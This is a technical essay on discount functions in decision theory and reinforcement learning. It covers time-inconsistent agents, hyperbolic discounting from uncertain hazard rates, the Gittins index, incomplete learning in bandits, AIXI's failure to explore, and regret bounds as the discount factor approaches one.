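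Playing this game is different from adopting some other discount function. Suppose we lower the reward for stopping at step 2 from 3 to 1. The player at step 2 now prefers to continue, so the player at step 1 continues too. The agent therefore picks the rewards 1, 1, 3 over an immediate 4, whereas before it took the 4. No single list of weights can produce both choices, because the agent's decision also depends on the rewards for stopping along the way.

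A game may also have several stable plans. At the row of exits, the two-step agent gets 1/2 if it plans to leave at any odd-numbered exit and 2/3 if it plans to leave at any even-numbered one, and both plans are stable. Lattimore and Hutter say there is surprisingly little research on how the players should settle on one plan, and they count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that a stable plan may not exist if the players cannot randomise. In one of their examples, an agent is in a state that costs it 2 per step, and escaping costs a further 4. The weight on a delay of d steps is half of 0.99^d plus half of 0.01^d, so a cost at the next step counts about half as much as one now. If the next player is going to escape, waiting costs the current player about 3, less than the 4 for escaping now,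 so it waits. If no later player will ever escape, waiting costs about 99, so the current player escapes at once. Neither "always escape" nor "never escape" is therefore stable.

Escaping with a probability of about 0.48 at each step is stable, because waiting and escaping then both carry a loss of 4. Escaping at every third step is also stable and needs no randomness, but the players have to know the date. Lattimore and Hutter's players can use the whole history, including the date, which is why their existence theorem does not need randomisation.

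Policy iteration, a standard way of calculating plans, fails on the same example. It repeatedly replaces the current plan with the best reply to it, but here the best reply to escaping soon is to wait, and the best reply to waiting is to escape. Cao and Wang prove that their version of the method, which adds a small bonus for randomising, alternates between the two forever in this case, but converges when discounting is steep enough. They observe that learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting mostly search for the plan the first player would like to bind everyone to, which later players may not follow.

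### Exponential factors that change over time

Even a simple change in the discount function can make the game hard to solve. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies players who each discount exponentially but with different factors. If the factors converge, all players after some step T can use the same policy, except when the limit is one of a finite number of values. We can then work backwards from T to find what the earlier players should do.

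Gan and colleagues consider discount factors that stay at some γ up to step T and then drop to 0. They prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to some subgame-perfect plan is then EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every such case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. With a constant discount factor, polynomial time is enough.

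The result depends on how we write down T. A deadline of one million takes seven digits to write, but working backwards from it takes a million steps. If the description had to be as long as T itself, the hardness would disappear. The difficulty also arises without conflicting preferences, since the proof sets up the rewards so that the game becomes ordinary planning with a constant γ and a deadline, which is already this hard. Gan and colleagues show that the problem gets easier if players ignore gains smaller than some ε and the factors converge quickly.

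### Rewriting the discount function

An agent might be able to change what its later selves want instead of playing against them. The LessWrong post *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012) suggests that a hyperbolic agent with perfect control over itself would fix its hyperbola to one point in time. If it does this today, the weight on day t stays at 1/(1+t), whatever day the agent is deciding on. The discount function is then age-dependent and passes the test for consistency.

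On day 30, when an ordinary hyperbolic agent takes the 100 dollars, the rewritten agent still prefers to wait a day for 110. It also becomes more patient over time. On the day of the rewrite, it gives the next day half the weight of the current one, but after 30 days it gives the next day 31/32 of the current day's weight, and after a year 366/367.

By today's preferences, no other rewrite is better, because this one makes every later self carry out today's best plan. The later selves don't want to undo it, because they have the anchored weights. But the outcome depends on when the agent acts. If it had waited until day 30, it would have anchored the curve there and would be far less patient on day 31 than if it had acted today.

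abramdemski thinks that people may do something like this imperfectly as they mature, by sticking to plans they have already made. They could also become consistent in the opposite way, by accepting that they will always discount steeply and living for the present. The post offers this as a hypothesis, and in the comments abramdemski doubts part of it after seeing evidence that people may discount more consistently than the post assumed.

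### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

A consistent agent can also have a hyperbolic discount curve. In 1998 Sozou considered rewards that might be lost before they arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor who may default and an animal whose food store others may raid. If the risk of loss per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is a constant λ, the discount weights are exponential, e^(−λt), as they are for a constant risk of death. If the agent doesn't know λ, it should average these weights over the possible values of λ, according to how likely each value is.

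Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ have the density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. The average chance of survival is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

These weights are exactly hyperbolic. They flatten at long delays because a reward usually survives that long only if the hazard rate is low, so low rates dominate the average.

If we asked this agent about 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 in 31, and then about 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow, its answers would look like those of someone about to reverse a preference. But it does not reverse when the time comes. Surviving for s days is evidence that the hazard rate is low, and Bayes' rule lowers its expected value from k to k/(1+ks). The weight on a further delay of d is then

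1 / (1 + kd/(1+ks)) = (1+ks) / (1+k(s+d)).

This is the original weight on day s+d multiplied by 1+ks, a factor that is the same for every later date. With k = 1, on day 30 the agent values the 110 dollars at 110·31/32, or about 107, and waits as planned. Learning from its own survival gives it the same weights as the agent that anchored its hyperbola to day 0.

More generally, Halevy (2005) proves in *Diminishing Impatience* that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is time consistent exactly when its preference for earlier rewards, apart from any risk, is exponential. The risk itself can follow any pattern. Human mortality rises with age after childhood, which on its own would make people less patient about the distant future. Halevy adds uncertainty about how frail a person is. People who survive learn that they are probably sturdy, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing.

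In *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, Saito (2015) assumes that people discount only because they might not receive a reward, and that the chance of receiving it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the delay grows. Under these assumptions, a person who maximises expected utility never reverses a preference as time passes. Researchers in psychology and biology often explain preference reversals by an unknown or falling hazard rate. Saito's result means that this explanation accounts for hyperbolic answers given on a single day, but not for people who actually change their minds.

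Saito shows that reversals can occur if people depart from expected utility, for example by preferring a likely small gain to a less likely large one but switching when both probabilities fall in the same proportion. Saito also mentions a model by Dasgupta and Maskin in which rewards may arrive at uncertain times and even expected-utility maximisers reverse. So a hyperbolic curve by itself does not prove that someone is irrational. We would have to ask the same people again later, as Halevy did with the students in Vancouver.

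### An exponential stand-in for hyperbolic people

A program that helps people has to predict their choices, which takes a lot of computation when people discount hyperbolically. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) approximate hyperbolic discounting by learning values under many exponential discount factors and averaging them, much as Sozou averaged over hazard rates. They also found that learning about several horizons at once often improved an agent's performance, whether or not the agent discounted hyperbolically.

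In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) ask whether a single exponential discount factor would suffice instead. In their model, a person can pursue a goal, such as finishing physical therapy, or settle for a smaller, nearer reward, such as watching television. An AI system can nudge the person to be more patient for one step, but should do so only when the person would otherwise miss the goal.

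For a person with hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt), Moore and colleagues use γ = 1/(1+k), the hyperbolic weight after one step. The hyperbolic curve falls most steeply over that first step, so the exponential model discounts each step at least as steeply as the person does. It therefore predicts the nearer reward whenever the person would choose it, and the system never misses a nudge that is needed. The proof assumes that the results of actions are certain, that the person chooses without randomness and that effort along the way carries no penalty. It also requires the system to plan as if a nudge made the person completely patient.

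This choice of γ causes some unnecessary nudges. With k = 1, γ is 0.5. Suppose the nearer reward is worth 0.6 and the goal is worth 1 but takes one step longer to reach. If the person could collect the nearer reward at once, they would value it at 0.6 and the goal at 0.5, so they would need a nudge, as the model predicts. If both are two steps further away, the person values them at 0.2 and 0.25 and chooses the goal without help. The model gives them values of 0.15 and 0.125, so the system nudges anyway. An older rule sets γ to e^(−k), which is 0.37 here. It also avoids missed nudges but causes more unnecessary ones.

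Moore and colleagues then tested the method on simulated people in 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states, dropping several of the proof's assumptions. The system had 100 episodes to learn how actions led from one state to another. Systems using the fixed exponential factor earned more than one using a hyperbolic approximation, even though the hyperbolic system was given the person's true k. The hyperbolic system predicted people's values more accurately but more often failed to nudge them when they needed it. When it was told from the start how actions worked, it did as well as a system with full information, so its weaker results came from combining a sensitive model with rough estimates. It also took far more computing time.

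Fixing the discount factor also worked better than learning it from behaviour, especially in early episodes, though the advantage shrank as goals became more distant. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from 1/(1+k) and adjusting it as data come in. The older rule did slightly better for people who are already patient.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the fixed-factor systems assumed that nudges had the largest possible effect, while the hyperbolic system used their true effect. This difference alone would make the fixed-factor systems intervene more readily. The simulated people also never reconsider their plans as time passes, so the experiments do not test whether an exponential model can handle preference reversals.

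## Why a fixed exponential rate makes it rational to stop learning

An exponential discounter's best policy can be never to try an unfamiliar option, as in the example of the two slot machines. A more general version of that example gives the exact chance of success at which trying the option becomes worthwhile.

Suppose a safe option pays s at every step. An untested option pays either 1 at every step or nothing at every step, and the agent thinks the chance that it pays 1 is p. A single trial shows which is true. If the option is good, the agent gains 1−s at every step from the trial onwards, which adds 1−s to the normalised value. If it is bad, the agent loses s for one step, and one step carries a fraction 1−γ of the total weight. The trial is therefore worthwhile if

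p·(1−s) > (1−p)·s·(1−γ),

which we can rearrange as

p > s(1−γ)/(1−γs).

With s = 0.5, the condition is that the odds in favour of the option, p/(1−p), must exceed the discount rate. The threshold for p is then 1/3 at γ = 0.5, 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 thinks the untested option has a 1 in 20 chance of being good. It values the safe option at 0.5 and a trial at 0.05 + 0.95·0.9·0.5 = 0.4775, so it stays with the safe option. This teaches it nothing about the untested option, so it faces the same comparison at every later step and never finds out. If the untested option is good, the agent misses half of the available reward forever. It has made no error by its own standard, because every policy that includes a trial has a lower expected value.

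Raising γ lowers the threshold roughly in proportion to 1−γ. So for any given positive chance that an option is good, an agent with a high enough γ below 1 will test it, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for every positive chance.

### Learning that takes time

One step is often not enough to learn anything useful. Suppose the agent must go without reward for d steps and then receives 1 at every step forever. This investment is worth γ^d, so it beats a steady 0.5 only if γ^d is above 0.5. At γ = 0.95, the investment is worth 0.513 if d is 13 and 0.488 if d is 14, so the agent will accept at most 13 steps without reward. The limit is 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999. This limit is the effective horizon rounded down, because the agent gives up 0.5 per step for the first d steps to gain 0.5 per step afterwards, which is worthwhile only if the first d steps carry less than half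 the total weight.

This agent knows exactly what the investment will bring and still turns it down. Uncertainty makes it even less willing to wait. Suppose the investment succeeds with probability p, and the agent otherwise goes back to 0.5 after the d steps. The condition becomes γ^d > 1/(1+p). At γ = 0.95, the agent will wait at most 7 steps if it thinks the chance of success is 50%, and at most one step if it thinks the chance is 10%.

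### Noisy rewards and the Gittins index

Most real options give noisy rewards. A drug that helps 80% of patients may fail the first three who take it, so the agent has to decide after each failure whether to continue. Mathematicians worked on this problem during the Second World War without solving it. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem exhausted Allied analysts so much that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

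John Gittins and David Jones published a solution for exponential discounting in 1974. They gave each arm of the bandit a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on the agent's beliefs about that arm. The index is the steady payment that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the arm at least once, with the right to switch to the payment later. In symbols,

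index = max over τ of E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where τ is a rule for when to stop pulling. The numerator is the discounted reward the agent collects before stopping, and the denominator is the discounted time it spends. If the arms are independent, the Bayes-optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index.

For the all-or-nothing option, the best stopping rule is to quit after one failure. The formula then gives an index of p/(1−γ(1−p)), and the agent tries the option when this exceeds s. This condition is equivalent to the earlier threshold. At γ = 0.99, an option with a 1 in 100 chance of being good has an index of about 0.503.

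Suppose an arm succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the agent at first considers every success probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The rule "quit at the first failure" then gives a ratio of 0.557 at γ = 0.5 and 0.677 at γ = 0.9. These are lower bounds on the index of an untried arm, because a more tolerant rule can do better. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) tabulates the index for such arms at γ = 0.99. Values for three discount factors follow.

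| Results so far | Expected success rate | Index at γ = 0.5 | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two failures | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Three failures | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The index is always higher than the expected success rate. The difference is how much immediate expected reward the agent will give up for information, and it grows with γ. For an untried arm, the difference is 0.06 at γ = 0.5 and 0.37 at γ = 0.99.

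Suppose the alternative is a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.55. All three agents try the uncertain arm first. If the first pull fails, the agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 switch to the safe arm. The agent with γ = 0.99 switches if the first three pulls fail. None of them ever returns, because an arm's index changes only when the agent pulls it. If the uncertain arm succeeds 80% of the time, the agent with γ = 0.9 has at least a 20% chance of abandoning it for good. The agent with γ = 0.99 has a 0.8% chance of failing on its first three pulls, and it may also give up after a later run of failures.

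### Sellers who never find the right price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found the same behaviour in a model of a shop whose seller does not know how demand depends on price. Each possible price is like an arm of a bandit, and the seller learns about it by charging it and seeing whether customers buy. The model assumes a finite set of prices, an infinite future and exponential discounting, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) describe in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually. Two shops with identical customers and identical initial beliefs can therefore settle on different prices simply because their first customers behaved differently. A later paper, *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, treats Rothschild's work as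 the classic account of pricing under unknown demand.

A seller who can charge any price can still fail to learn about demand, even though a small change in price costs little and could be informative. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of exactly 1, both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale.

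Suppose the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3. The expected chance of a sale is then 1 − 0.5x, and a price of 1 maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. Both formulas give the same chance of a sale at this price, so no customer's decision changes the seller's beliefs. A seller who considers only the next customer will therefore charge 1 forever and earn an average of 0.5 per customer, although the best price would earn about 0.54 or 0.53, depending on which formula is true.

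That seller is extremely short-sighted, with γ = 0. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that more patient sellers can have the same problem. For some pairs of linear demand formulas, a seller who discounts exponentially and experiments optimally has a positive chance of setting prices that converge to the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues, whose model has no discounting, found two modified versions of the short-sighted policy that avoid this problem. Under these policies, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

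Learning can also stop in much more general problems. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studies a discounting agent whose actions affect both its rewards and what it learns. The paper proves under general conditions that the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. In some cases, an agent following the optimal policy does learn everything.

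In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) generalised results on bandits by Rothschild and by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram. They proved that an agent who discounts exponentially and follows the optimal policy has a positive probability of pulling the best arm only finitely many times and settling on a worse one. This incomplete learning theorem applies when the arms are independent, meaning that pulling one does not change beliefs about another.

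The Gittins index explains why. As the agent keeps pulling an arm, it has less left to learn about it, and the arm's index approaches the arm's true average reward. Two arms with different averages therefore cannot both have the highest index infinitely often, so the agent eventually pulls only one. Early bad luck can push the best arm's index below the true average of another arm. The other arm's index may then stay above the best arm's, in which case the agent never pulls the best arm again.

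The arms' independence matters because, if each pull also gives information about the other arms, even an agent that never explores deliberately will find the best arm in some problems.

### Regret that grows with every step

The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is its undiscounted regret over the first m steps. An agent with a positive chance of settling on the wrong arm does badly by this measure. If that chance is q and the arm yields Δ less reward per step than the best one, the expected regret grows by about q·Δ per step. Lattimore and Hutter contrast this linear growth with algorithms whose regret grows only with the logarithm of m.

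In the example with γ = 0.9 and a 1 in 20 chance that the untested option is good, an agent that never tries it loses 0.05·0.5 = 0.025 per step on average. An agent that tries it once loses 0.95·0.5 = 0.475 on average and nothing after that. If every step counts equally, the trial is better when the agent runs for more than 19 steps.

When rewards are noisy, no fixed number of trials is enough, because the chance of mistaking the better arm for the worse one falls exponentially with the number of pulls but never reaches zero. A mistake that lasts for m steps loses up to Δ·m in reward. To keep the expected loss small, the chance of a mistake must be around 1/m, which takes a number of pulls proportional to ln m. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the slowest possible for an algorithm that does well whatever the arms' averages are.

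An exponential discounter has no reason to gather this much evidence. It values a permanent improvement of Δ per step at Δ/(1−γ), in units of a single step's reward, no matter how long it will run. This limits how much evidence is worth gathering, so some chance of a mistake always remains.

A popular algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, keeps exploring. It pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus falls when the agent pulls the arm and rises slowly while it pulls others, so the agent eventually returns to an arm it has neglected. A neglected arm's Gittins index, by contrast, stays the same. For two arms, *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives the bound

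expected regret ≤ 2 + 8·ln(m)/Δ.

We can compare this with the agent that has γ = 0.9, a safe arm with a reward of 0.55 and an uncertain arm with a true success rate of 80%. Here Δ is 0.25 and the agent has at least a 20% chance of abandoning the better arm after the first pull, so its expected regret is at least about 0.05 per step.

| Steps | Discounting agent, expected regret at least about | UCB, expected regret at most |
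|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 223 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 297 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 444 |

UCB's regret bound is higher than the discounting agent's regret at first, but lower after roughly 5,500 steps. This comparison favors the discounting agent, because its figure is a minimum and UCB's is a maximum. According to *Bandit theory part I*, the constant 8 can be reduced to 1/2, which would make the main term about 28 after a million steps. A more patient discounting agent loses less, but its losses still grow linearly. At γ = 0.99, the possibility of three failures at the start is enough to produce an expected regret of 0.002 per step, or 2,000 over a million steps.

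Jacko describes the two approaches as rival schools. The school that followed Robbins puts finding the better arm ahead of what the agent earns along the way. The school that followed Gittins weighs learning against earning, with the discount factor implicitly setting their relative importance. As γ approaches 1, an agent using the second approach also becomes reluctant to give up on an arm. Kelly proved in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* that the optimal policy then approaches the simple rule of pulling the arm with the fewest failures so far. Under this rule, the agent returns to a neglected arm as long as the others keep failing.

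### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, is a good test of whether sufficiently broad beliefs would avoid this problem, because its beliefs are about as broad as possible. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and more to simpler ones. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner.

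Hutter conjectured that AIXI's choices would approach the best possible, at least on average over time. In *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), Laurent Orseau disproved this and showed that the problem affects any prior the agent keeps fixed. The journal version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), applies to agents with any computable horizon.

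Leike gives a short version of the proof. The environment has a "stay" action, which pays 1/2, and an "explore" action, which leads through a long series of unrewarded steps and then back to the start. If the agent leaves at step t, the detour is long enough to take up all but a fraction 1/t of its remaining discount weight. At γ = 0.95, a detour starting at step 1,000 lasts 135 steps, and one starting at step 1,000,000 lasts 270.

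Suppose the agent explores infinitely often in this environment. Each time it leaves, its true value is at most 1/t, which goes to zero. A Bayesian agent's forecast of its own rewards becomes accurate in the long run, so its expected value at these moments must also go to zero. But the agent's prior gives this environment some positive weight w, and because the environment is deterministic, nothing the agent sees there can reduce that weight. Staying would give the agent 1/2 per step there, so its best expected value is always at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring after some step.

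Suppose a second environment is identical up to that step, but exploring afterwards brings a reward of 1. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it stays forever and receives 1/2 when it could have received 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The cause here is that the agent explores only when its beliefs make exploration look worthwhile, and the set of environments is so broad that exploring can always lose it nearly everything. A short horizon is not the cause. The proof works for every computable discount function, including those whose horizon grows with the agent's age, because the detour grows with the horizon.

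The horizon matters more in environments where the agent can always recover. Leike discusses a result of Hutter's for environments, such as bandits, with a finite number of states that the agent can always reach again. If the horizon keeps growing, the Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally in every such environment, because exploring the whole environment takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which eventually becomes a negligible part of the horizon. With a bounded horizon, the wrong prior can stop the agent from learning.

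Leike constructs such a prior and calls it dogmatic. We choose any computable policy, and for each environment we add a copy that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, then gives no reward from that point on. Suppose the copies get 99% of the prior weight. As long as the agent follows the policy, it sees the same things in a copy as in the original, so its experience gives no evidence about which one it is in. It expects at most 0.01 from departing, because only the originals could still give it reward. It will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

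A belief in permanent punishment can deter an agent from learning, whatever its horizon. If the agent knows it can always recover, the worst it can expect is a temporary punishment, such as 200 steps without reward. At γ = 0.95 this is almost as bad as a permanent one, since only about 0.004% of the discount weight falls after those steps. An agent with a growing horizon would eventually decide that learning the truth is worth 200 steps without reward.

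Steep exponential discounting gives an agent a short horizon, but the agent can still learn if it explores even when exploring has lower expected value than acting on what it already knows. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) describes an agent for exponential discounting that resembles AIXI but adds sufficiently long periods of exploration, which become less frequent over time. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every deterministic computable environment. The paper also proves that no computable agent can achieve this, so this one is not computable.

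*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) lists the lack of exploration and the sensitivity to priors as separate flaws of AIXI, and tests simplified versions of the agent in software. In one experiment, the agent searched a 10-by-10 grid with walls for a square that dispensed rewards. One version knew there was exactly one dispenser, and stopped searching when it found it. The other gave each square its own high chance of containing a dispenser, so it kept exploring and earned less on average. The second version explored more only because it wrongly believed there was more to find.

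### Whether the agent loses anything it cares about

Refusing the investment is broadly consistent with the agent's own preferences, because it discounts the later rewards it gives up. With γ = 0.95, the rewards that follow a 14-step wait hold slightly less than half of the total weight. Earning 0.5 throughout is therefore worth more to the agent than waiting, and an accurate description of the investment would not change its choice.

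The reply doesn't work for the single trial. If the untested option is good, the agent loses 0.5 at every step, starting with the first. Its regret is 0.5 by its own weights, as large as a perfectly patient agent's would be. The refusal is reasonable because the agent believes the option has only a 1 in 20 chance of being good.

The belief could be wrong. Suppose half of all such options are good. A trial would then be worth 0.5 + 0.5·0.45 = 0.725 to the agent at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the safe option. The agent would want to try if it knew this, but it can only get the evidence by trying. With γ = 0.99 and the same mistaken belief, it would run the trial and find out. Steep discounting can therefore make an agent lose rewards it cares about, because a mistaken belief seems not worth checking.

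Even when the belief is correct, the lost rewards are distant only from the agent's starting point. At step 1,000, the agent cares about the current reward as much as it cared about the first one at step 1. It still refuses the trial, so it never regrets its earlier choice. But someone who runs the agent for 1,000 steps and counts every step equally expects to lose 25 units of reward, whereas a single trial would have reduced reward by 0.475. Whether this makes the agent's discounting a mistake depends on whose preferences should count.

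An agent can also learn every parameter the data can reveal while losing almost no expected value, as measured by its initial discount weights. Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that such a nearly optimal policy always exists, alongside other nearly optimal policies that behave very differently in the long run. For example, suppose the agent postpones a trial that has a 1 in 20 chance of success, with γ = 0.9. At step 1, the trial would reduce its expected value by 0.0225. At step 50, the same trial reduces it by only about 0.00013, by the weights the agent had at the start. A designer could therefore schedule the trial for step 50, but would have to enforce the schedule. When step 50 came, the trial would again reduce the agent's expected value by 0.0225, and the agent would prefer to cancel it.

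## Why regret vanishes only as the discount rate goes to zero

An agent that explores as well as possible still loses something at the start, because its first choice is a guess. Suppose one of two options pays 1 at every step, the other pays nothing, and the agent has no idea which is which. Whatever it does first is right in one of the two cases and wrong in the other. This costs 1/2 on average, at a step that holds a fraction 1−γ of the total weight, so the average regret over the two cases is at least

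(1−γ)/2.

A policy that tries one option and switches if it gives no reward loses exactly this much, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Later success cannot reduce this regret. An agent with γ = 0.9 that makes no mistakes in the million steps after the first still has an average regret of 0.05, because regret counts from the first step, which always has a tenth of the weight.

The same argument works for any discount function whose weights have a finite sum W. If the first step has weight w₁, the average regret is at least w₁/(2W). For power discounting with weights 1/t², W is about 1.645, so the first step holds 61% of the weight and the regret is at least 0.30, six times the figure for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9. The power discounter becomes far more patient as it ages, but by then the loss has already occurred. Giving the first step no weight would let the agent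 learn there without loss, but wouldn't remove the regret in general, because we can choose an environment where the agent sees nothing useful until the first step that does carry weight.

So the obstacle is keeping the discount function fixed, whatever its shape. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves a time-reversed version of this result, in which a forecaster's most recent losses carry the most weight. If the weights have a finite sum, the latest step always holds at least a fixed share of the total, and no forecaster can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. If the sum is infinite, the average regret can vanish, though sometimes very slowly. For example, when the weight on a loss is inversely proportional to its age, the average regret after n steps shrinks only like 1/ln n.

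### When chance decides which option pays

In that example, one trial settled everything. Now suppose a fair coin decides at each step which of two options pays 1 and which pays nothing, and the agent sees both results each time. Every policy earns 1/2 per step on average, but one option will turn out to have done better by luck, and we can measure the agent's regret against that option.

Let ε_t be +1 if the first option pays at step t and −1 if the second does. The normalised value of the luckier option exceeds 1/2 by half the absolute value of

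(1−γ)·(ε₁ + γ·ε₂ + γ²·ε₃ + …).

Khintchine's inequality says that the average absolute value of a sum with random signs is at least 1/√2 times the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Here the squares 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … add up to 1/(1−γ²), so

regret ≥ (1−γ) / (2√2·√(1−γ²)) = (1/(2√2))·√((1−γ)/(1+γ)).

The bound is about 0.081 at γ = 0.9, 0.025 at γ = 0.99 and 0.008 at γ = 0.999. It shrinks roughly as the square root of the discount rate, so dividing the discount rate by 100 divides the bound by only about 10.

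Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, found the exact worst case for a closely related problem. The steps count equally, but the game ends with probability 1−γ at each step, and an adversary decides which options give a reward. They measure regret against the option with the higher total when the game ends. They prove that the adversary can do no better than toss a fair coin, which gives an expected total regret of γ/(2√(1−γ²)). This formula allows the game to end before the first step. If the first step always happens, the regret is 1/(2√(1−γ²)), as Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016) show in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses*. Multiplying this by 1−γ to normalise it gives (1/2)·√((1−γ)/(1+γ)), exactly √2 times the bound from Khintchine's inequality.

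The best algorithm in this game follows each option with the probability that it would finish ahead if coin tosses decided the rest of the game. When one option leads by five wins, the algorithm follows it with probability 0.95 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.75 at γ = 0.99, because a longer game leaves more time for the lead to disappear. Adding a third option raises the worst-case regret by one-third.

A random stopping time gives the agent the same expected reward as discounting but makes the benchmark harder to match. The benchmark is then the best option in hindsight for the rounds actually played, whereas under discounting it is the best single option for the whole discounted sum. Kamble and colleagues calculate that at γ = 0.9 the worst-case normalised regret is 0.115 with a random stopping time and at most 0.093 with discounting. The fair coin is close to the worst case under discounting too,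 with a regret of about 0.092.

The discounted problem also has an exact solution for γ = 0.5. The best strategy is to choose at random on the first step and then always follow whichever option gave a reward on that step. The first step weighs as much as all later steps together, so the other option can never overtake it. The regret is 0.25, the same as the first-step loss of (1−γ)/2.

For γ closer to 1, a standard algorithm called Hedge does nearly as well as possible. It chooses each option with a probability that falls exponentially with the option's discounted losses so far. The table compares its guarantee for two options with the lower bounds.

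| γ | Loss from the first step alone | Fair coin, any policy, at least | Random stopping time, exact worst case | Hedge with discounting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Hedge's worst-case regret grows slowly with the number of options. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, has a worst-case regret of about √(T·ln(k)/2) over T equally weighted steps with k options. Going from two options to a hundred multiplies this by about 2.6.

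All these figures are normalised, and regret goes to zero only as a fraction of the reward available. Total regret rises with the discount factor. With a random stopping time, it is 1.15 at γ = 0.9, 3.5 at γ = 0.99 and 11.2 at γ = 0.999. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) likewise reports that an agent that has to work out which of two states it is in collects more reward and accumulates more regret when the discount factor is higher.

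### Bad luck and ignorance

For the fair coin, regret against the best policy for the true environment is exactly zero at every γ, because that policy cannot predict the coin either and earns 1/2 per step like every other policy. Regret against the hindsight benchmark is different because it includes bad luck as a loss.

It is still a sensible benchmark for an agent that makes no assumptions about where its rewards come from. Such an agent cannot tell a run of luck from a real pattern, and the lower bound limits what the agent can guarantee. But the bound does not show that an agent facing random rewards must do badly compared with the best policy for the true environment.

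A square root appears under that standard too, for a different reason. To detect a difference of Δ between the average rewards of two options, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations. If Δ is about √(1−γ), it needs on the order of 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps it cares about. The agent is therefore unsure which option is better for much of its effective lifetime, and loses on the order of √(1−γ). The hardest problem changes with γ, however. For any given pair of options, Δ is fixed, and the agent has more and more time to detect it as γ approaches 1.

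### Kosoy's criterion

Kosoy's formal definition of a learnable class requires a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every environment μ in the class

V*(μ, γ) − V(μ, π_γ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

V* is the normalised value of the best policy for μ, and V is the value of π_γ in μ.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to part of Kosoy's research programme, proves several results about this definition. All classes of bandits are learnable. So are classes of environments with a finite number of hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. A countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are, because we can list the environments in order and use policies that learn only the first n. As γ approaches 1, we let n grow slowly enough that the regret in each of the first n environments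 is below 1/n. Every environment is eventually among the first n, so its regret goes to zero. This construction requires that the policy can change with γ.

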